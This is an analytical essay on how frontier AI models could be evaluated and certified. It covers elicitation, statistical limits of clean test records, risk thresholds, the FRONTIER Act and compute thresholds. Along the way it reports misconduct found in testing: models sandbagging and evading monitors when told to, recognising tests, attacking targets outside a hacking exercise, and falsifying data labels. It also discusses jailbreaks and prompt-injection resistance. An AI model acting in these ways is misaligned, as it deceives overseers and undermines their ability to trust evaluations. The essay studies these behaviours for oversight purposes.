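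A benchmark can also miss a harmful change. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between test results before release and behavior in the real world. In one study it cites, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

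Studies with human participants come closer to measuring the real danger. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has studied more than 30 frontier systems. In one of its studies, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

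This is much better evidence than a quiz score, but what it implies about risk depends on how many people would have succeeded without the model. Multiplying the odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7 would raise a success rate of 2 percent in the internet group to about 9 percent, and a rate of 20 percent to about 54 percent. Someone with a feasible protocol must still carry it out, although the institute reports that access to a model has also helped novices succeed at difficult laboratory tasks.

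Such studies are expensive, so they tend to be small. Anthropic commissioned an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher than the others, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and one of the other teams beat a specialist's team on every measure. The results suggest that the model closes much of the gap in expertise, but five teams are far too few to measure how much.

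### Why a poor score is weak evidence

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. It includes removing refusals, writing good instructions, and building scaffolding, software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffolding around one model and raised its success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model itself. With the institute's best scaffolding, a model could reach a 25 percent success rate using about 13 percent as much text processing as before, which makes the same ability cheaper to use.

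A low score shows only that the model failed with a particular set-up and amount of effort. Someone with better tools or more patience may succeed later. A high score on a realistic task is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model can do the task, provided it did not see the answers in training. Certifiers should treat the two results differently, especially since outside testers usually have little time. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release.

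Models could also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute found that some models can do this when told to, but had not detected any model doing so unprompted during its tests. OpenAI found that, when instructed to, GPT-6 Astra can sandbag undetected and sometimes evade the systems that monitor its work as an agent.

### Models that recognize tests

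Evaluation awareness means that a model detects that it is being tested. This matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave. If a model behaves well because it has detected the test, its behavior is weak evidence of how it will act elsewhere.

Testers can detect some of this awareness because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo recorded little misbehavior, but given these rates and the short testing period, it concluded that the result was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, which would have left a certifier with no basis for a certificate.

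Developers have run into this for more than a year. In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to publish full results from scenarios that tempted its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to commit blackmail and other crimes (Willison, 2025). The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic suspected that it detected tests even when it did not say so. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, although the effects on behavior had so far been modest.

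One remedy is to make tests harder to tell from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had GPT-6 Astra produce a new final turn for each, while another model simulated the responses of any software Astra used. A judge model asked to pick the genuine conversation chose Astra's version 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it could not tell them apart. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.76 percent in the original conversations.

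A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered whether the environment was fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was fake, the test exaggerated the danger. The institute could not yet say whether this was the case, and a certifier could not have determined it from the counts.

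### When tests stop separating models

A test becomes saturated when most models score near the top, so it no longer shows which models are more capable or more dangerous. OpenAI has retired two sets of tests for prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in material the model will read) because recent models had saturated them. It has also replaced some older safety tests with harder ones, built from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly.

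Harder tests reveal differences between models again but make progress difficult to track. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier reports are generally not comparable with the new ones. Because it picked the hardest conversations, the error rates do not show how often the model fails in ordinary use. A criterion such as "fewer than 1 percent unsafe answers" would mean something different each time the developer changed the questions.

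A dangerous-capability test can stop being useful well before models reach a perfect score. An easy test can rule out a dangerous capability in a weak model, because a model that fails it after serious elicitation is unlikely to manage the real task. Once every frontier model passes, the test can no longer rule out the capability in any of them. On the virology questions, Anthropic reported scores between 0.55 and 0.59 for its three most recent models, more than twice the expert average, which it uses as its threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

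A high score on a saturated test does not establish that a model is dangerous. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored high enough on a simulated influence campaign to fall in the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. That may well be right, but Anthropic decided how much the score should count after seeing it. A certifier would want the developer to put that decision in writing before running the test.

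### When test set-ups disagree

Even a good set of questions can produce different results when the testing software changes. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 (0.59 to 0.56) before Anthropic updated the software for its virology questions, and lower (0.55 to 0.59) afterward. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right. But if the passing score had been 0.57, the update would have changed Opus 5's result from pass to fail and Mythos 5's from fail to pass.

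Safeguards can also make it unclear which model a score measures. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports this problem in outside tests of Claude Fable 5, which blocks some requests that its filters flag as risky. In Anthropic's own applications, an older model answered those requests, and the switch appeared only in a separate log. The interface that most evaluators used returned a refusal instead. Each evaluator had to decide whether to count a refusal as a failure or let the older model try, so some scores reflected Fable 5 alone and others reflected both models.

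Test results can also be wrong because of simple mistakes. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra results on September 3, 2026, and corrected some of the health scores on September 22 because it had misconfigured the test. Measurement can still be useful despite these problems, but a criterion must specify the software, the settings, the number of runs and the treatment of refusals, and small differences in score should not decide who gets a certificate.

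### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 percent, since any higher rate would make the result even less likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

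| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | Thirty testers who each fail to break a safeguard |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | Runs in which Apollo Research saw no falsified data |
| 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 | OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, with no flags at the highest severity |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | What a developer would need to show a one-in-a-million rate |

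Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. Computers can run that many short exchanges, but if each trial took a specialist an hour, the work would occupy about 1,500 people for a year. One in a million is also not necessarily a low rate for a popular service, since 100 million requests a day would produce about 100 failures daily.

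The calculation assumes that testers notice every failure. OpenAI relied on another model to flag misbehavior in its replayed tasks. If that model caught only half of the most severe cases, the upper bound would double to about 1 in 9,000.

A more serious assumption is that the trials represent the situations in which people will use the model. Apollo's 20,000 clean runs came from a simulated research task in which Astra labeled data, and the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate labels would cause. When only that explanation was removed, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent), about eleven times the upper bound from the clean runs. Repeating one scenario thousands of times gives a precise rate for that scenario and very little information about others. OpenAI acknowledges that a zero rate on its hacking test does not establish that Astra would respect every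 boundary in the real world.

### Why attackers break the arithmetic

Developers can try to collect trials that represent ordinary use, but in deliberate misuse the attacker chooses the trials. Suppose a filter fails on one request in ten million, and only when the request has a certain unusual form. Random testing would almost never find the flaw. An attacker who discovers that form will use it every time, so for that attacker the failure rate is close to 100 percent. The attacker can also tell others, so one discovery can undo a safeguard for everyone until the developer fixes it.

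Attackers can also retry. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of hidden instructions in material from third parties. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 3 percent chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, estimated that chance at 8.5 percent, using 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. Its estimate for OpenAI's previous model was 27.0 percent. Both results are evidence of improvement, but readers of a certificate that included only the 99.79 percent figure would be far too confident in the model's resistance to attack.

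The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which thirty skilled testers spent two weeks trying to defeat a model's safeguards and failed. If each tester counts as one independent trial and real attackers resemble them, as many as one attacker in ten could still succeed. If the testers shared ideas, or if attackers have months, that figure is too low. For these reasons, safeguard testers mostly measure how much work a successful attack takes.

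### What safeguard testers measure

The most informative tests look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute has found one in every system it has tested. The forbidden information these methods extract is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. Every system the institute has tested would have failed a criterion that required no universal jailbreaks, so a usable criterion has to be based on how much effort a jailbreak takes.

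That effort has grown for some models. The institute compared the defenses against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in about 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required the expert to invent a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Someone with the right skills could still break the second model's safeguards in less than one working day.

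The improvement is also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies says it took about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but the same model is much easier to break in other areas. Simple, widely known methods still work on some recent models from other developers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are especially hard to protect because users can cheaply remove the trained refusals, and the developer can't fix flaws in copies already downloaded. Across the models in a public competition, the institute found almost no correlation between capability and resistance to attack. Resistance depended instead on how much the developer had invested in defenses. This is encouraging for certification, because a criterion that rewards such investment could make models harder to break.

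Hours of expert effort are still a rough measure. Bengio and colleagues note that results depend on who is on the testing team, what instructions and tools they have, and how many rounds of attack they attempt. They also cite researchers who question whether such testing is reproducible. The institute cautions that its measure shows whether a model complies with harmful requests, but not whether the model's answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

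Testers must also state which defenses they tested. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the additional filters used in public. This is a sensible way to test one layer, but nobody should estimate the strength of the whole system by multiplying the layers' failure rates, because attackers will look for attacks that defeat every layer. If the model's training and a separate filter each stop 99 percent of attacks, we can expect only 1 attack in 10,000 to get through if their failures are unrelated.

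Filters also block some harmless requests, and testers report how often as the false-alarm rate. Without this figure, a high rate of blocked attacks means little, because a filter that blocks everything would score perfectly. Even a good filter can flag more harmless requests than malicious ones when attacks are rare. If 10 of every million requests are malicious, a filter that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag about 10,000 harmless requests for every 9 or 10 malicious ones. Biologists and security researchers would complain, and the developer would be tempted to loosen the filter after certification.

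Anthropic accepted this drawback when it released Claude Fable 5.1, the publicly available form of Mythos 5.1, with stronger safeguards. Because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and said that its filters would continue to block some harmless work. Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch but more than Claude Opus 5. False-alarm rates are easier to establish than resistance to attack because ordinary users are not trying to defeat the measurement and the developer can sample millions of real requests.

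Specialists grade security for a model's weights differently, by the strongest attacker it should stop, from lone amateurs to the best-funded state intelligence services. An assessor can fairly easily check individual controls, such as the encryption and tighter access rules that OpenAI introduced for Astra, and can hire a team to attempt a theft. The top grades are much harder to verify, because no private testing team has the resources of a major intelligence service. A failed theft attempt also has the same limits as evidence as a failed jailbreak.

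### Why a pass ages

A passing result depends on the safeguards in place and on the attacks that testers knew at the time, and both change. OpenAI has strengthened its protections against hacking misuse with every launch since February 2026 by adding new kinds of filters and changing how it trains the model. Each change probably helped, but it also meant that earlier test results described a system that no longer existed. A later change could also weaken the protection, for example if the developer loosened a filter to reduce false alarms.

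Attackers also learn over time. The weakness that took ten minutes to exploit had presumably taken longer to discover. Developers respond by testing new models against the attacks that worked on old ones. GPT-5.6 Sol looked much weaker than Astra on one of OpenAI's collections of attacks partly because OpenAI had chosen attacks that defeated its earlier models. Attackers will now adapt to Astra as well. Better scaffolding can also make a model more capable after its release, as the UK AI Security Institute's two weeks of work showed, so a finding that a model fell below a capability threshold can become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

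New information from outside the tests may also change the conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low," citing greater uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews with new checks after major changes and continuous automated monitoring. This is more demanding than an annual certificate, but a fixed expiry date would be arbitrary when the safeguards might change a week after the audit.

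### What could serve as a criterion now

A finding that a model has a dangerous ability is reliable enough to act on. If a model performs as well as experts on a realistic dangerous task, a criterion can require the developer to treat it as dangerous and apply stronger safeguards. Two assessors with the same results would usually agree, and a mistaken finding would lead to unnecessary caution rather than unnoticed danger. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability is not yet reliable enough to excuse the developer from those safeguards, unless the model fails badly after serious, documented elicitation.

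Assessors can also check today whether a developer tested properly. They can confirm that the developer removed the model's refusals for testing, tested the version it later released, reported uncertainty, and recorded how often the model recognized the test. For safeguards, a criterion can require that known attacks fail, that the developer measure false alarms on real requests, and that particular controls protect the weights. It can also require that outside experts with stated skills and access search for a universal jailbreak for a stated number of hours without finding one.

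Claims that a model will behave well when nobody is testing it are much less reliable, and so are precise estimates of how often safeguards fail against deliberate misuse. Certifiers should not rely on either yet, or rank developers by small differences in their scores. The IVO assessing safeguards against biological misuse could certify that a skilled team had attacked them for 200 hours without getting past them. To call the safeguards adequate, it would also have to explain why 200 hours is enough, which depends on how much risk is acceptable.

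## Can anyone say how much risk is acceptable?

An assessor who calls 200 hours of failed attacks "enough" has chosen a level of acceptable risk, even if nobody wrote it down. Safeguards that hold for 200 hours may fail after 300, so the IVO in the biology example has to accept some chance that a patient attacker gets through and kills people. An IVO that tolerates a 1-in-1,000 chance of this each year might sign the certificate, while one that tolerates only 1 in a million probably wouldn't, even if the two agree about what happened in the test.

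### Ways to set the level

The most direct way to say how much risk is acceptable is to set a numerical risk threshold. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They recommend that developers state a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Developers could use the risk threshold more directly if the estimates improve. The three also think regulators should ultimately set the risk threshold.

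Converting one kind of threshold into the other is hard. Suppose a government would tolerate a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that a model makes a mass-casualty biological attack possible, and that twenty people a year would seriously attempt one. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by at most 5 in a million. By the 3/*n* bound, researchers would have to test about 600,000 volunteers and see no successes to show that the success rate was that low. In practice, an evaluator would have to estimate each stage of an attack separately and multiply the estimates. The number of people who would try is also a guess.

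Developers have mostly adopted capability thresholds without publishing the risk thresholds meant to justify them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the frameworks that some developers then published name capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. An auditor can use these frameworks to determine when safeguards are due, but not how much risk may remain once they are in place. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar gap, since it requires developers to define risk tiers by capability but makes numerical risk estimates optional.

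A certifier could instead compare a new model with one that people already use. Running the same tests on both models cancels out some of the errors that make absolute estimates unreliable. The European code excuses developers from some outside evaluation if their model is about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer. But the comparison only works if the older model's risk was acceptable, and small increases in risk add up. If each release is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the last, the risk could nearly double after seven releases.

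The remaining option is to weigh a model's risks against its benefits, as the FRONTIER Act would. Regulators of older technologies have used all of these methods, and in two industries they settled on numbers for acceptable risk.

### Where nuclear power and aviation get their numbers

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a nuclear accident should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. Americans then had roughly a 5-in-10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal works out at about 5 in 10 million a year. Nobody can observe a rate that low at one plant, so the commission's staff use more practical benchmarks, including less than one case of severe damage to a reactor's core in 10,000 years of operation.

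To estimate that rate, engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, and work out which equipment would have to fail next. They multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the paths. Many of the probabilities come from records of pumps, valves and diesel generators that failed in service or in routine tests. The estimate can still be wrong, but engineers can check it against actual accidents. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, worse than the American benchmark, although the reactors differed in design and a single tsunami caused three of the five.

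Aviation's best-known risk limit also began with a count of accidents. For large passenger aircraft, regulators require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable," which they interpret as a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused around a tenth of these, so one per 10 million hours was a reasonable limit for all system failures together. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

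Frontier AI has no comparable record and no run of catastrophes to count. Its safeguards don't fail independently, as two generators might, and developers replace their models within months. Even in aviation, regulators don't assign a failure probability to software. They require more rigorous development and checking where a fault would be more serious. A government could still apply the 0.1 percent rule to AI, which would settle the question of values, but assessors would have no reliable way to find out whether a model was under the limit.

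### The thresholds that developers set

The three leading American developers have each defined a capability threshold for help with biological weapons.

| Developer and document | Who gets help | What the help must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 system card | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making and using a known chemical or biological weapon |
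| OpenAI, April 2025 framework ("High" level) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework (first "uplift" level) | People with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at a severe scale, judged in reference scenarios |

Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold, because expected harm combines likelihood with severity. OpenAI's has the clearest baseline, because it compares new models with what was available on a fixed date. If the baseline moved, each release would make the next look less dangerous. But all three depend on adjectives. The UK AI Security Institute found that models multiplied novices' odds of writing a feasible virus protocol by 4.7. One assessor might consider that "meaningful" help, while another might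 not without seeing the novices do the laboratory work.

In 2025, all three companies took precautions before they had shown that a model was dangerous. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse and theft. It had not concluded that the model crossed the threshold for biological weapons but, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule that out. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, while acknowledging it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, which the company sets below the threshold to leave time to respond. Anthropic followed the same approach in finding that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" its threshold.

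Because the tests are immature, it makes sense to require developers to act whenever they can't rule a capability out. This also makes the threshold easier to audit, because an assessor can check whether the developer had good enough evidence to rule the capability out. But *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that developers justify releasing a model partly by citing upper bounds on its risk, and warns that benchmarks may soon be unable to supply those bounds. A developer that can't rule the capability out then has to show that its safeguards reduce the risk far enough, and a capability threshold doesn't specify how far that is.

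The companies have also changed their thresholds and what follows from crossing them. In April 2025 OpenAI cut its capability levels from four to two, "High" and "Critical," and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the adjustment publicly and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's biological threshold used to describe a substantial increase in someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. In September 2025 the company reworded it to refer to expected harm.

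Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the promise to hold back a model whose required safeguards were not ready. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may be less safe. This argument is serious, and OpenAI's clause about rivals has a similar logic. It also means that competition affects how much risk a developer accepts. A compliance auditor would have to pass a developer that followed its new rules exactly, even if the old rules would have stopped the release.

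### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The July U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would take the choice of standard away from the developer, at least for adequacy. It is fairly exact about severity, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a model evading control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight. Information doesn't count if people can already find it in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model of this kind.

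The bill sets no limit on the probability of such an incident. Risk mitigation is "acceptable" if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), which preceded the bill in June, contained nearly the same test.

Suppose two competent assessors apply it to a model that speeds up drug research. They agree that the model will save 200 lives over the next year, and that a biological attack made possible by the model would kill 100,000 people. They disagree only about the chance of such an attack.

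| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 | 200 |
| Deaths in an attack | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of an attack this year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 1,000 |
| Verdict | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

The verdict changes when the chance of an attack passes 200/100,000, or 1 in 500, which lies between their estimates. Experience won't settle the disagreement soon enough to help. By the 3/*n* bound, ruling out a rate above 1 in 500 would require 1,500 model-years without an attack, which would take 75 years if twenty comparable models were in use at any time.

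A tenfold difference in risk estimates is plausible. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months exchanging arguments about catastrophic risks. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the forecasters' was 0.38 percent. Estimates of a model's benefits are uncertain too. If assessors also differed tenfold about how many lives a model would save, their ratios of benefit to risk could differ a hundredfold.

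There is a good case for counting a model's benefits as well as its risks. A strict limit on risk could keep a model off the market even if it would save far more people than it endangered. The US Food and Drug Administration also weighs benefits against risks when it approves medicines, and few people would want it to consider only side effects. But the agency has clinical trials that measure the benefits and many of the harms in the same patients. An IVO would have to estimate both, and much of the evidence about benefits would come from the developer.

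The test also allows risks that a developer could remove with little loss of benefit. In the example, suppose a filter would reduce Assessor A's expected deaths from 100 to 10, but would block enough legitimate research to cause 5 deaths. The filter is plainly worth adding, yet the model passes without it because 200 is already more than 100. British safety regulators require companies to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", even when the risks are already below the legal maximum. The FRONTIER Act's definition contains no such requirement. It would also allow a model with ten times the benefits to carry up to ten times the risk, even if the people who bear that risk are not the ones who benefit.

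Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* defends the division of labor in the July bill. Specialists would assess the developers, while the Department of Commerce would set licensing criteria and intervene only over an imminent catastrophic risk. This makes good use of scarce expertise on technical questions. But knowing more about models doesn't qualify anyone to decide for the public whether saving 200 lives justifies a 1-in-500 chance of 100,000 deaths.

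The government couldn't avoid the question entirely, since the bill would require it to revoke an IVO's license if models that the IVO had verified failed to achieve acceptable risk. The IVO would keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. Officials would need their own risk estimate to enforce this. Neither a quiet year nor a disaster would prove whether Assessor A had been right, since even events with a 1-in-1,000 chance sometimes happen. The bill also provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on licenses. A panel could publish a range of probabilities for every IVO to use. That would make verdicts more consistent, and other experts could at least criticize the disputed number.

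Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised bill still relies on IVOs. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the IVOs would probably still have to make many of the decisions about acceptable risk themselves. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test them before any internal or external use. Elected officials would then be accountable for the level of risk, but their evaluators would have the same weak evidence about probabilities.

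### How the compute threshold lost its meaning

Lawmakers also need a threshold to decide which models a law covers, and they thought they had one that anyone could check. Under the July text, a frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, a total that two people working from the same records should agree on. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer couldn't stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages.

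The number came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which inspired the high thresholds in many later American bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the same threshold in a September 2025 Senate bill as deliberately high, so that it would cover only frontier-class models and not routine commercial AI. The assumption was that a developer needed about that much computing power to reach the frontier.

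On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many considerably less. The figures include reinforcement learning and other later training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out, so they are comparable with the count in the bill. Some models may have used more, and a commenter on the same post guesses that Anthropic's largest models exceeded 10²⁶.

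*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish commented the same day. He said that some of the models below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power Claude took to train. Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, so only someone with access to the records could easily check whether a model met the threshold. Legislators had set it without those records.

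Under the July text, a developer's duties would depend on whether it had ever trained a model above the 10²⁶ line. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that in the bill's lowest tier, any developer that has crossed the line must publish information and report incidents, whatever it earns. A company that had only trained models below the line would not be a "frontier developer". Even if it earned more than $5 billion and released one of the most capable models in the world, it would need neither an auditor nor an IVO. A developer that had crossed the line would have to apply its framework only to its models above it. If Anthropic's largest models are above 10²⁶, the bill would cover the company but leave out most of the models it released in 2026.

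The regulator could not have corrected this. The July text allows the Under Secretary to raise the compute threshold but not to lower it, a limit that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticized before Anthropic released its figures. The same clause instructs the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency." Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary could only keep it the same or raise it.

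The drafters were presumably worried about the opposite problem. As chips become cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, and a fixed threshold would eventually cover ordinary models from developers nowhere near the frontier. That concern is reasonable, and both problems can exist at once. The threshold may cover a large but unremarkable model and miss a small, efficient and dangerous one, and moving it in either direction makes one of these errors worse.

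McCandlish would accept more of the first error to avoid the second. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's transparency act, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. The lower threshold would probably bring more Claude models under regulation, and McCandlish said Anthropic might be affected more than most rivals because it believes its training is more efficient. He also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that this security incident, which involved OpenAI, led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to seek new language in the act on containing AI systems.

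A lower number would also go out of date. If developers needed only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same ability, a tenfold reduction would keep the number useful for only about two more years. Kaplan discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn much of what they know about solving scientific problems and writing code. Kaplan thinks any such limit would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks.

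McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do, as well as how much computing power went into them. The European Union already comes closer to this. Its compute thresholds are lower than the American ones, and regulators can also designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk. Counting operations can still be an easy way to decide which models to examine first, provided that someone has the authority to add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

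## Should a certificate rest on how a developer works?

Nobody can yet measure how much risk a frontier model poses or say how much is acceptable. But an assessor can find out whether the developer looked for dangers before release, who decided the model was ready, and what the company did when a test went badly. Process-based criteria set requirements for these practices. Regulators of meat plants, chemical works and airliner software have used such criteria for decades. The aviation regulators face a similar problem, because they have to certify a level of safety that no test can demonstrate.

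### Rules about planning

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) identifies three points at which a regulator can intervene in a firm's work. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or steps. A performance-based rule requires a result, as outcome-based criteria do. A management-based rule requires the firm to plan. The firm must identify its hazards, choose its own precautions, monitor them, correct what goes wrong and keep records that an inspector can read.

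American meat plants have worked this way since the late 1990s. A plant must identify each point on its production line where it can control contamination, such as cooking. The rules don't specify a limit for each point, so the plant sets its own, decides how often to check, and states in advance what it will do if a batch falls outside the limit. Inspectors can read the plan and the records. They used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but the results can arrive after the meat has left the plant.

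Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules where results are hard to measure and firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one prescribed method to suit them all. Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition. It meets the second less obviously, because its methods change quickly, although the few companies that build frontier models use similar ones. A law that prescribed the best tests of 2024 would now require several that are saturated.

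This kind of regulation is also easier to enforce when there are so few developers. The US Food and Drug Administration could visit each fish processor only once a year. In about half of those visits, the production line it had chosen to inspect was idle, so the inspector only read the paperwork. A regulator overseeing a dozen developers could review every plan before it took effect and keep staff on site.

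Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the theory to AI. They would have developers document what a system is for and how it could fail, attack it during training to find weaknesses, and repeatedly plan, act, check and correct. Outside auditors could inspect the results. One of their examples is the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona one night in 2018. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not consistently classify her. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plans might have asked for more testing at night. Nobody can know whether that testing would have saved her, but a reviewer can find a gap in a written test plan before anyone is hurt.

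Process-based criteria also suit frontier AI because they still apply when a model changes. A developer can be required to retest after every major change, since a test result describes only one model with one set of safeguards. The records developers keep also help whoever writes the next standard. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, makes this case for California's transparency act. The companies hold much of the expertise, so the act lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. A state that doesn't yet know what to require can learn from what several developers have tried.

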